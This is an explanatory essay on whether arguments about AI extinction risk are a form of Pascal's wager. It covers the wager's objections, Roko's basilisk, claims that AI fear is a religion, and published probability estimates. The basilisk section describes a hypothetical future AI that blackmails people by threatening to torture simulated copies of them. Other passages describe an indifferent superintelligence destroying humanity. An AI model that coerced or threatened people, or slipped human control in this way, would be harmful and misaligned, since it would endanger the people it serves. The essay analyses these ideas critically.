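# Is Reasoning About AI Risk a Form of Pascal's Wager?

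## Pascal's wager: how the argument works and where it is attacked

Pascal's wager is a seventeenth-century argument for belief in God by the French mathematician Blaise Pascal. He argued that belief is the better bet because the believer may win an infinite reward and risks very little. Pascal did not try to prove that God exists. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people who doubt that AI could kill or disempower humanity now use the name as a criticism. They say that those who fear AI repeat Pascal's move by using an enormous stake to make up for a missing or tiny probability. A review in The New Republic of Robert Wright's book *The God Test* discusses Pascal, then Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to build it, and then present-day talk of AI as a god or a devil.

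### The argument

Pascal relied on two ideas that now belong to decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty: credence and expected value. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, which reflects a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency. Someone who thinks rain is about 30 percent likely has a credence of 0.3 in rain. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, the philosophers Hájek and Jackson mention car insurance and umbrellas among the ordinary uses of expected value. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is worth −1 whatever the weather, getting soaked is worth −10, and staying dry without an umbrella is worth 0. Carrying the umbrella then has an expected value of −1, and leaving it at home has an expected value of (0.3 × −10) +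 (0.7 × 0) = −3. Carrying the umbrella is the better choice only while the credence in rain stays above 0.1, so checking the forecast could change the answer.

Pascal sets out the wager in a few pages of the *Pensées*, a book of notes he never finished. He writes that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that everyone must still choose ("you must wager"), because someone who puts off the choice is already living as an unbeliever.

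In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, Alan Hájek finds four arguments in Pascal's passage. One needs no probabilities: if God exists, the believer gains everything, and if not, the believer loses nothing, so belief can never turn out worse. Another assigns God's existence a probability of one half. Another, in the closing lines, says that the believer leads a better life on earth whether or not God exists. Philosophers usually use "Pascal's wager" to mean the remaining argument, in which the believer may lose something and the credence in God may be very small. Hájek gives this argument three premises.

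1. Either God exists or God does not, and a person can wager for God or against God. The outcomes have the values in the table below, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers.
2. Rationality requires a credence in God's existence, p, that is greater than zero.
3. Rationality requires the act with the highest expected value, when there is one.

| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
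| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Few people can believe something just by deciding to. Pascal therefore tells the unbeliever who wants to wager for God to behave as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief follows.

The calculation is short:

Wager for God: (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁) = ∞

Wager against God: (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃) = some finite number

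Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, and adding or subtracting a finite amount doesn't change it. So the top line comes to ∞ for any positive p, whether it is one half or one in a billion.

If the prize is finite, the wager depends on how likely God is to exist. Suppose the religious life lowers a person's happiness by 10 units if there is no God, and heaven is worth 1,000. The bet is then worthwhile only for people who put the probability of God's existence above roughly 1 percent. If heaven is worth a million, the threshold falls to about one in 100,000. With an infinite prize, any probability above zero is enough, so even an atheist with the faintest doubt should live religiously.

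The wager does not strictly need an infinite prize. Hájek and Jackson point out that only finitely many people will ever consider it, so someone among them has the smallest nonzero credence, and a finite prize big enough to persuade that person would persuade everyone else with a nonzero credence. (Pascal's mugging, a separate puzzle from 2007, also relies on a finite but vast promise.) The wager depends on someone setting the prize so high that the size of a person's credence makes no difference, as long as it is above zero.

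### The objections

The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that his table needs many more than two columns. In the eighteenth century Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. If a Muslim God rewards Muslims and punishes Christians without end, the same arithmetic also supports practising Islam. Paul Saka, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, draws up a larger table in which each worshipper gets an infinite reward if the right god exists and an infinite punishment if the other one does. Every row then contains both ∞ and −∞, and their sum is undefined. The rival gods don't have to be ones that anyone worships. Saka describes a "Professor's God" who rewards people for staying sceptical in the absence of evidence and punishes those who took up religion out of self-interest.

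Pascal's defenders mostly reply that the rival gods are not equally plausible. Jeff Jordan would dismiss outlandish gods that have no tradition behind them. William Lycan and George Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect being is the simplest candidate and therefore the most probable. James Franklin says that Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians of 1660, to whom only Catholicism and atheism were serious possibilities. Saka answers that such readers knew about Islam, Judaism, several kinds of Protestantism and the pagan religions. *Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?*, a post on the rationality blog *Overcoming Bias*, gives a more general version of the reply. It argues that rival gods cancel out only if their probabilities match exactly, which would be odd given how much data the world contains.

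That seems right, but it removes the wager's main attraction, because someone who has to ask which god is likeliest is weighing evidence again. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, model this with surreal numbers, a system in which infinite quantities obey ordinary arithmetic, so that half of an infinite value is less than the whole. They imagine a person considering three gods. Zeus rewards his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena saves everybody, and Apollo rewards atheists and damns the rest. If the person's credences are 0.5 for Zeus, 0.3 for Athena, 0.1 for Apollo and 0.1 for no god at all, following Zeus has the highest expected value. If they are instead 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, atheism does. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager is not "an end run around the evidence".

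In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) argues that the conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and wagers for God on heads and against God on tails. The expected value of this plan, which philosophers call a mixed strategy, is half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is still infinity. A plan to wager for God only if a certain lottery ticket wins also has infinite expected value. So does ignoring the wager and going for a beer, because there is some chance that the drinker will end up a believer anyway. Every act therefore has the same infinite expected value, and the argument no longer singles out belief. The wager has wide reach because any positive probability is enough to make the expected value infinite, and this same feature causes the problem.

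Several philosophers have tried to break the tie. Schlesinger adds a rule that among acts of infinite expected value, one should choose the act that makes the prize most probable. Bradley Monton argues that a person whose coin lands tails has the same reason to toss again, and so will eventually get heads. Elizabeth Jackson and Andrew Rogers observe that anyone would prefer a 90 percent chance of an infinite good to a 10 percent chance of it, and conclude that the rule that any fraction of ∞ is still ∞ must be wrong for such goods. They can get the result they want with surreal numbers, which make a coin toss for salvation worth half as much as wagering outright. Hájek grants that such repairs can make the argument valid, but objects that they do not fit Pascal's theology. If half of salvation is worth less than the whole, then twice salvation would be worth more, and salvation would no longer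 be the best thing possible. Jackson and Rogers would rather give up that doctrine than the preference for better odds. The dispute matters less outside theology, because the coin-toss problem arises only for infinite values. A 50 percent chance of a finite prize, however large, is worth about half as much as the certainty of it.

A strict atheist can reject the second premise. By the usual convention zero times infinity is zero, so a person whose credence in God is exactly zero has no reason to wager. The standard reply is that such certainty is dogmatic, and that only impossibilities deserve a credence of zero. A reader could also decline to assign any credence, since Pascal himself says that reason can decide nothing about God. The expected value of wagering is then undefined, and an undefined value can't be ranked above a finite one. Hájek has argued that a similar problem arises if a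 person's credence is a vague range that includes zero. Susanna Rinard answers that if God's existence is a contingent matter, rationality rules out a range that includes zero just as it rules out zero itself. Either way, Pascal is in the awkward position of needing readers who are too ignorant to settle the question by evidence but confident enough to hold a definite credence above zero.

Another objection is that the bettor may have too much to lose. Early in the passage Pascal writes that whoever loses the bet loses nothing, but his imagined opponent replies, "I may perhaps wager too much." Pascal partly concedes the point by calling the stake finite, though a finite stake may still be considerable. Saka mentions the happy hedonist and the miserable puritan, cases in which unbelief makes for the better life if there is no God. Pascal also admits that his cure for unbelief will "deaden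 your acuteness", and the original French, *vous abêtira*, literally means that it will make you a beast. W. K. Clifford argued in 1877 that people who believe things on insufficient evidence harm everyone else by encouraging credulity.

Pascal replies that the believer gains even in this life, by becoming honest, humble, generous and a sincere friend. The evidence on religion and happiness is mixed. According to an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, some studies find that belief raises the well-being of individuals and lowers that of societies. A defender of the infinite version can concede that the believer loses out in this life, because no finite loss outweighs an infinite reward. If the reward is finite, the size of the loss and the probability of the reward both matter. Michael Rota, a contemporary defender of the wager, addresses his argument to people who think Christianity is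 at least 50% likely to be true.

### Four features of wager-like reasoning

Most of these objections do not depend on the argument being about God. They apply to any reasoning with the following features:

- The stake decides the matter at any probability above zero. In Pascal's table the infinite entry does this.
- The probability is tiny or has no evidence behind it. Pascal begins by saying that reason cannot settle the question.
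- Rival possibilities that recommend the opposite are missing, as the other gods are from Pascal's two columns.
- The arguer treats the cost of accepting as negligible ("you lose nothing").

Arguments about technology sometimes take the form of Pascal's wager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1970s dispute over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The philosopher Stephen Stich criticised an argument for a total ban, which he attributed to a writer named Mazzocchi. The argument was that the research might produce a strain of bacteria against which people are helpless, and should be banned if this has "even the smallest possibility of occurring". Under that rule, nobody has to estimate the probability, consider the downsides of a ban, or ask whether the same research might one day protect people from a natural epidemic. Some writers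 make the AI argument in this form too. Hájek and Jackson report that Derek Leben deliberately drew the parallel with Pascal in a 2020 article, arguing that the risks of pursuing AI outweigh the benefits because it might bring an infinite loss.

A large stake is not one of the four features, and it is not a flaw in itself. One commenter under *Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?* defended the wager by comparing it to fire insurance, which most buyers pay for and never claim on. The comparison holds for the size of the loss and for little else. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn down. Households care enough about the premium to shop around for a lower one. Nobody has reason to think that buying a policy risks an equal and opposite disaster. A sensible owner would cancel the policy if fires became a thousand times rarer, or if a year's cover came to cost half the price of the house, even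 though the house would be worth as much as before.

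## Roko's basilisk and the charge that AI fear is a religion

In Roko's basilisk, a future AI punishes people who did not help to build it. This is the AI argument that most resembles Pascal's wager, and people often mock it as "Pascal's wager for nerds". *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) calls it a "transhumanist Pascal's Wager", and World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko's basilisk* (2025) calls it "the Pascal's Wager of Singularitarianism". Singularitarianism is the belief that machines will soon surpass human intelligence and transform the world.

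### The thought experiment

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted the idea on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Roko imagined that AI development goes well and produces a single, extremely powerful AI devoted to human good. Such an AI would want to exist as early as possible so it could start helping. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about existential risks and gave less than "100% of their disposable incomes" to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, making the AI more likely to arrive. Many of the people it meant to punish might be dead by then, so in the usual telling the AI makes simulated copies of them from surviving data and tortures the copies. The basilisk of legend kills with a glance, and the name fits because the threat is aimed at people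 who have thought about it.

Roko drew on decision theory to argue that an AI that does not exist yet could threaten people. *Roko's basilisk*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, explains the reasoning with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, recommends defecting, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But if the players are exact copies of each other, they will choose alike, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, in which players take account of this connection between their choices even though neither choice causes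 the other.

Roko noticed that the players could live at different times. Suppose Alice lives now and Bob will live later. Alice knows exactly how Bob makes decisions, including that he will do things she likes if she leaves him money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. She then seems to have a reason to pay him before he is born. In the basilisk, Alice is a present-day reader and Bob is the AI.

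A reader who feels threatened has to accept several assumptions:

- Someone will build an AI this powerful, and it will reason in the way Roko described.
- The AI can reconstruct a dead person from data, and the reader has a reason to care what happens to the copy.
- The reader understands the AI's reasoning well enough for its future policy to affect a choice made today.
- The AI will actually carry out the punishment.

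Yudkowsky rejected the argument at length in a 2014 comment on Reddit. He argued that once the AI exists, people have already helped or failed to help, so torturing copies of them uses up resources and achieves nothing. He admitted that this objection is weaker for people who accept theories like his own, which allow an agent to keep a commitment even to its own disadvantage. But those theories require each side to know a great deal about the other, and he thought that "literally nobody on Earth" knew enough about a future AI to be blackmailed by it. The AI would also do better to let people believe in the threat without using resources to carry it out. Another defence is a policy of refusing all blackmail, since nobody gains by threatening a person who never gives in. Decision theorists have not yet worked this out formally, but *Roko's basilisk* points out that if timeless decision theory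 turned out to recommend giving in to blackmail, that would be a reason to doubt the theory.

### The ban and the legend

Yudkowsky's first reaction gave a very different impression. The anthropologist Beth Singler's *Don't read this post* (2016) reports that he stepped in four hours after Roko posted, called him an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for more than five years. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had never believed Roko's version, but had feared that somebody might repair the argument and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. He also admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled".

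The ban made the basilisk famous. Outsiders concluded that LessWrong's users must believe in it, and the users could not correct them on their own site. In a 2014 article for Slate, David Auerbach called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and wrote that at least some LessWrong members accepted all of its assumptions. *Roko's basilisk* replies that Slate and others who repeated this claim gave no evidence for it apart from the ban. Most commenters had rejected Roko's argument as soon as it appeared.

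Some people did take it seriously. Roko mentioned a person at Yudkowsky's research institute who had nightmares about it. Wikipedia's article on *Roko's basilisk* reports that Ziz LaSota, the leader of a group known as the Zizians, believes the basilisk is real, and The New Republic links the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky's remark in 2014 that nobody had "actually been bitten by it" now looks too confident, although the argument is no sounder because a few people believe it.

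Roko meant the basilisk as an objection to building the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind. Many retellings also get this backwards, presenting it as a way to frighten people into donating to AI research. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring out a mob with pitchforks rather than more donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

### How far it resembles the wager

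The popular version of the basilisk clearly has three of the four features of wager-like reasoning. Eternal torture is a stake large enough to outweigh any doubt about the probability. Nobody has evidence about how a future AI would treat people who did not help it. And the story leaves out rival AIs that would do the opposite. In Ben Roth's short story *Roko’s Wager* (2022), the AI takes revenge on its creators for bringing it into "this world of boredom and pain".

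Roth's AI is as easy to imagine as Roko's, so the many-gods objection works here, and probably better than it does against Pascal. Pascal's defenders can appeal to tradition or simplicity, but it is hard to see why an AI that tortures the idle would be more likely than one that tortures its makers. A believer might answer that developers will aim for a benevolent AI, which would be glad that they built it. But as Yudkowsky objected, torture and blackmail go against ordinary human values, so an AI that shared those values would not punish anyone in this way.

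The remaining feature, a cost the arguer treats as negligible, fits less well. Roko's AI demands all of a person's spare income, which looks small only when compared with an eternity of torture.

The basilisk also differs from Pascal's wager in other ways. Pascal insists that everyone has to bet, but a person who has never heard of the basilisk is safe from it. Someone who accepts the basilisk therefore has a reason to keep quiet about it, while someone who accepts the wager has a reason to spread the word. Pascal does not need to explain what God gains by rewarding believers, but Roko's AI is supposed to punish people so that the threat gets them to help build it, and by the time it can punish anyone, it has already been built. God's existence does not depend on how people bet, whereas nobody will build the basilisk if everyone ignores the threat.

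### Why refuting the basilisk does not refute the extinction argument

The basilisk and the argument that AI could cause human extinction lead to opposite advice. People who give in to the basilisk's threat should help build the AI as soon as possible, while those who accept the extinction argument want developers to slow down, take more care or stop. Refuting the basilisk therefore removes a bad reason for building a powerful AI, but does not show whether building one is dangerous.

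The reasoning behind the extinction argument is different too. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of the argument, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if powerful AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Aaronson's *Book Review* quotes Yudkowsky's well-known line to the same effect, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". This argument does not involve punishment, simulated copies or influence running backwards in time. Ignorance would not protect anyone either, since an indifferent AI would not care who had heard of it.

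Both arguments assume that people may build an AI far more capable than themselves. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* relies on this. It grants that some people who fear AI reject every version of the basilisk, but takes the story as a sign of the powers they ascribe to a superintelligent machine. A sceptic may well be right that no machine will have such powers, but showing this requires an argument about machines, which the sceptic would need even if Roko had never posted anything.

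### The comparison with religion

Critics also cite the basilisk as evidence that fear of AI is a religion for people who think they have none. Singler's paper *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* gives an academic form to this idea, treating the basilisk as "implicit religion", a case of religious stories and categories reappearing in a community that considers itself secular and looks down on religion. She draws no conclusion about whether the fear is justified, and says in her summary of the project that she will not debate the thought experiment's logic or validity.

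Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, calls the basilisk "AI hell" in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. He argues that the technology world keeps recycling religious patterns because people evolved them to cope with anxiety about life and death. He cites Way of the Future, an actual church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered for the worship of an AI "Godhead". Epstein says the basilisk has a larger and more influential community of believers than this church, but he doesn't name any of them.

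The software developer Maciej Cegłowski charged that AI fear is a religion in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words, under the heading "Religion 2.0". He says the imagined AI is all-knowing, all-powerful, and either benevolent or a devil. He also says that believers feel they must act at once, and that they need money. He counts four ways a superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recirculated the talk.

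In a 2023 essay for his investment firm a16z, Marc Andreessen called the fear of AI a "millenarian apocalypse cult". He took a definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming upheaval that will transform society, and inserted AI into it phrase by phrase. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) breaks the pattern into six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot concludes that the resemblance makes warnings about AI "of less concern in the making of policy".

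These writers conflate the claim that the fear of AI resembles a religion in its form with the claim that the fear is false or has no evidence behind it. They have shown a good deal of resemblance, but that does not establish that the fear is unfounded. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last moment how to divert an asteroid. An accurate warning from astronomers would fit the same pattern, so fitting it cannot show that a warning is false. Scott Alexander made a related complaint in Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017), about an essay that sorted futurists into types without arguing for any view of the future.

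The religious comparison can also be made against AI enthusiasts. Thelot's first and last stages, the imperfect human body and the digital paradise, come largely from people who want to build that paradise. Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* (2026) describes lectures in which the investor Peter Thiel casts the Antichrist as a force blocking a transhumanist heaven. Andreessen later published a manifesto with many sentences beginning "We believe", which the Genetic Literacy Project called a "religious catechism". If resembling a religion made a forecast less credible, the enthusiasts' promise of abundance would be less credible too.

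Cegłowski has a better argument than the resemblance between AI fear and religion. He asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who make an ironclad case that a UFO will arrive in two years. A listener who takes what he calls the inside view weighs their arguments and is convinced, while one who takes the outside view notices the robes and the remote compound and remembers that cults can be persuasive. The outside view is sensible for somebody who cannot check the arguments. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 dated predictions of the apocalypse, and that many failures are a fair reason to start out doubtful. The list is an imperfect guide, though, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of extinction. The outside view also only helps the listener decide how much to trust the visitors. Somebody still has to check whether the UFO is coming, and Cegłowski evidently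 agrees, since he spends much of his talk arguing about intelligence and computers.

Andreessen also calls the fear of AI unscientific and asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" Nobody can test human extinction, but the forecast of it depends on smaller claims that people can investigate, such as whether AI systems acquire goals their developers did not intend and whether developers can correct them. Andreessen denies one of these claims when he writes that AI "doesn't have goals" because it is not alive. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* objects that he says little else about the danger and mostly psychoanalyses the people who worry about it.

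Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers what guests said on one podcast and does not judge who is right, but evidence can bear on these disagreements more than it could on a matter of faith.

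Cegłowski's talk opens with a question raised in 1945 about whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether such a reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. He thinks the science of the mind is still at the stage of alchemy. If so, nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI, which is equally a problem for people who say AI is safe and people who say it isn't.

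## Is the claimed probability of AI extinction tiny or unfounded?

### Doctorow's objection

*A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), by the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow, describes his onstage discussion with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, in Montreal in April 2026. Bengio expects AI to become much more powerful, and fears that without a public-spirited version of it, manipulation and surveillance will cause enough chaos to endanger civilisation. His initiative, LawZero, aims for an international consortium that would build open, auditable and safe AI as a public good. According to Doctorow, Bengio insisted several times that the possibility of such chaos made it "wildly irresponsible" not to act.

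Doctorow heard a version of Pascal's wager in this. That is understandable, since nobody has to ask how likely an outcome is if its possibility is enough to justify action. Bengio may be wrong, but he is not relying on a remote chance. Doctorow also describes him as "very certain" that AI is about to become superhuman, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 treaty proposal, quotes his 2023 estimate of a 20 percent probability of a catastrophic outcome.

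Doctorow objects to the wager by asking, "how do you know when you've lost?" He says people have spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to create a godlike AI, without success. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, wants another two or three trillion, and Elon Musk talks of surrounding the sun with solar collectors to power the computers. If the builders can blame every failure on too little computing power, no failure can show that they were wrong.

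This is a fair question for people who spend money on building AI, but Bengio was asking for money to make it safe. If the builders give up, or if AI stops improving, the reason to pay for precautions goes away too. The objection still partly applies, because if fifty years pass without a catastrophe, one side can say that the precautions worked and the other that there was never any danger. Aircraft inspectors can't tell whether they prevented a crash on any single flight either, but they can compare airlines that skip inspections with airlines that don't. No such comparison is possible for human extinction. Bengio also wants his consortium to build AI, so Doctorow could reasonably ask him what result would make him stop.

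Doctorow ends by offering Bengio a "side-bet". They would first build public digital infrastructure to free countries from American technology companies, and if a dangerous AI were still a threat afterwards, Doctorow would help fight it. He wants that infrastructure anyway, so he can make the offer without believing in the danger. His real disagreement with Bengio is that he doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it intelligent. If he is right, the probability of extinction is low, and he doesn't need the comparison with Pascal's wager.

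### Large stakes and small probabilities

Yudkowsky gave the standard reply to such comparisons in *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy* (2009). He had remarked that losing an infinite future would outweigh any number of finite mistakes, and someone asked whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. He answered that the wager fails because Pascal's God is extremely improbable and rival gods are just as likely, not because the payoff is large. In his view, people who hear about a large payoff are reminded of Pascal's wager and assume its other features also apply, including the tiny probability.

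His main example was cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later, which he thought had a good chance of working. A reader can doubt that and still accept that the probability has to be judged separately from the stake. The accusation is fairer when a speaker describes an enormous stake without giving a probability, which is how Doctorow understood Bengio.

In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who plans a life around "a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff" is almost certain to fail. He worried that people call real dangers remote. Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that nuclear chain reactions might be possible, wanted Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously. Fermi answered "Nuts!" and explained that there was only a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten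 percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

Yudkowsky rejects the reading of this story as a lesson in multiplying a small probability by a large harm. He thinks Fermi had no physical reason to go as low as ten percent, because known physics already suggested that a chain reaction would work. He also suspects Fermi would have said one percent, or one in ten thousand, if he had foreseen Rabi's answer. A doubter can easily produce such figures by listing everything that has to happen before a disaster and leaving out the other ways it could come about. A doubter can also produce them by grouping the person giving the warning with all the cranks who have thought the fate of the world depended on them.

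Yudkowsky picked a case in which the warning proved correct, and Szilard could point to physics that other people could check. The same reasoning made Yudkowsky confident about molecular nanotechnology, which he admitted was still an open question. The story shows that a respected expert can call a possibility remote without good grounds, but not that experts who doubt AI extinction lack good grounds.

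In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price draws on risk management to argue that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it needs to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in the booster rockets. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a comparison with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the human species.

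Price's rule sounds like Pascal's because it counts smaller probabilities when the stakes are bigger. Unlike Pascal, he accepts that some probabilities are too low to act on. He concedes that the rule could prohibit almost anything if somebody claimed a big enough disaster, but replies that this hardly matters for AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". His limit of one in 10 million is a thousand times smaller than a probability that Yudkowsky considers too small to pursue, so people who take AI risk seriously disagree about when a probability becomes too small.

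In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the blogger Ozy Brennan reports asking people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction is in the next decade. They answered 10, 20 or 50 percent, and sometimes 99. Nobody said one in a sextillion (10²¹) and then argued that the risk still matters because of the vast number of future lives. Brennan's own estimate is perhaps 1 percent, which is about the share of Americans behind bars or the chance that somebody has red hair. Brennan also gives a reason to discount the higher answers, which is that people who find the evidence for extinction convincing are more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

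Brennan compares critics of AI precaution with the companies that opposed action on acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change because the effects were uncertain. By the time everyone was certain, much of the damage would have been done. The comparison is a good argument against waiting for proof, but it is less helpful for judging how likely the danger is. Scientists could measure acid rain and the ozone layer during those debates, while nobody can yet measure a superintelligent machine.

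### Current estimates

Researchers simply announced many of the best-known figures. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in TIME in October 2026 that there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he adds that he is "not claiming precision" and that the figure reflects basic disagreements that people will not resolve in time. Evan Hubinger puts the risk above 10 percent within a decade, according to CBS News's *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told reporters that the risk was at least 10 percent and called that "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His former colleague Alex Turner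 put it at one in three within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists older estimates ranging from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20 percent to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent. It warns that many of these people give no time frame, and that some mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of human control. Researchers who give a figure publicly are also more likely to be worried than those who don't.

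Surveys and forecasting tournaments reduce this last problem by putting the same question to many people. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events. According to Rose Hadshar, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion between June and October. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

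In May and June 2026, the same institute asked a panel of experts about a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports separate answers for a world where AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

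| Who answered | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |

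None of these medians is Pascalian. Even the superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 260, nearly forty times the chance that Yudkowsky rejects. The panel's lowest figure, for a catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow, is 0.08 percent, or 1 in 1,250. But the lowest quarter of the superforecasters gave answers so low that Narayanan and Kapoor could not distinguish them from zero on the tournament's graph. For someone who considers extinction that unlikely, a demand to act on it because the stake is so large could well be Pascalian.

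The answers also depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study, used a reworded question from the 2023 researcher survey to poll a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend an event about the danger. The median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. Kauk put the original question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 percent, with much less disagreement. This result adds little evidence, because the models' answers probably reflect published polls.

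### The origin of the numbers

A large probability can still be unfounded. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) complains that Hubinger's 10 percent "sounds scientific" although no data support it. This criticism is stronger than the claim that the probability is tiny, because wager-like reasoning can also rest on a probability without evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor give the most careful version. They argue that governments should not base policy on forecasts of extinction, though they do not object to such forecasting as an academic exercise.

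Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a skeptic. One is to use past frequencies, as insurers do when they look at how often drivers of a certain age in a certain city have accidents. But AI has never caused human extinction, and the events that forecasters compare it with, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide little evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Forecasters can sometimes use theory instead. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often a large one should occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

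Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record at ordinary forecasting is very weak evidence of skill with rare disasters, so it gives little reason to trust a forecaster who doesn't explain a method. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never reports anything below 1 percent, so a one-in-a-million danger is reported as 1 percent. Their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and even there their scores barely differ. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better, and under another around a trillion. Someone who exaggerates rare risks ten-thousandfold could therefore have an excellent record.

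Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk tend to be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety circles a high estimate can be a way of showing commitment. One scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to aim high. Under the heading "Beware Pascal's wager", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1 percent risk seems to justify drastic measures such as halting AI development, so a guess can end up deciding policy for the whole world.

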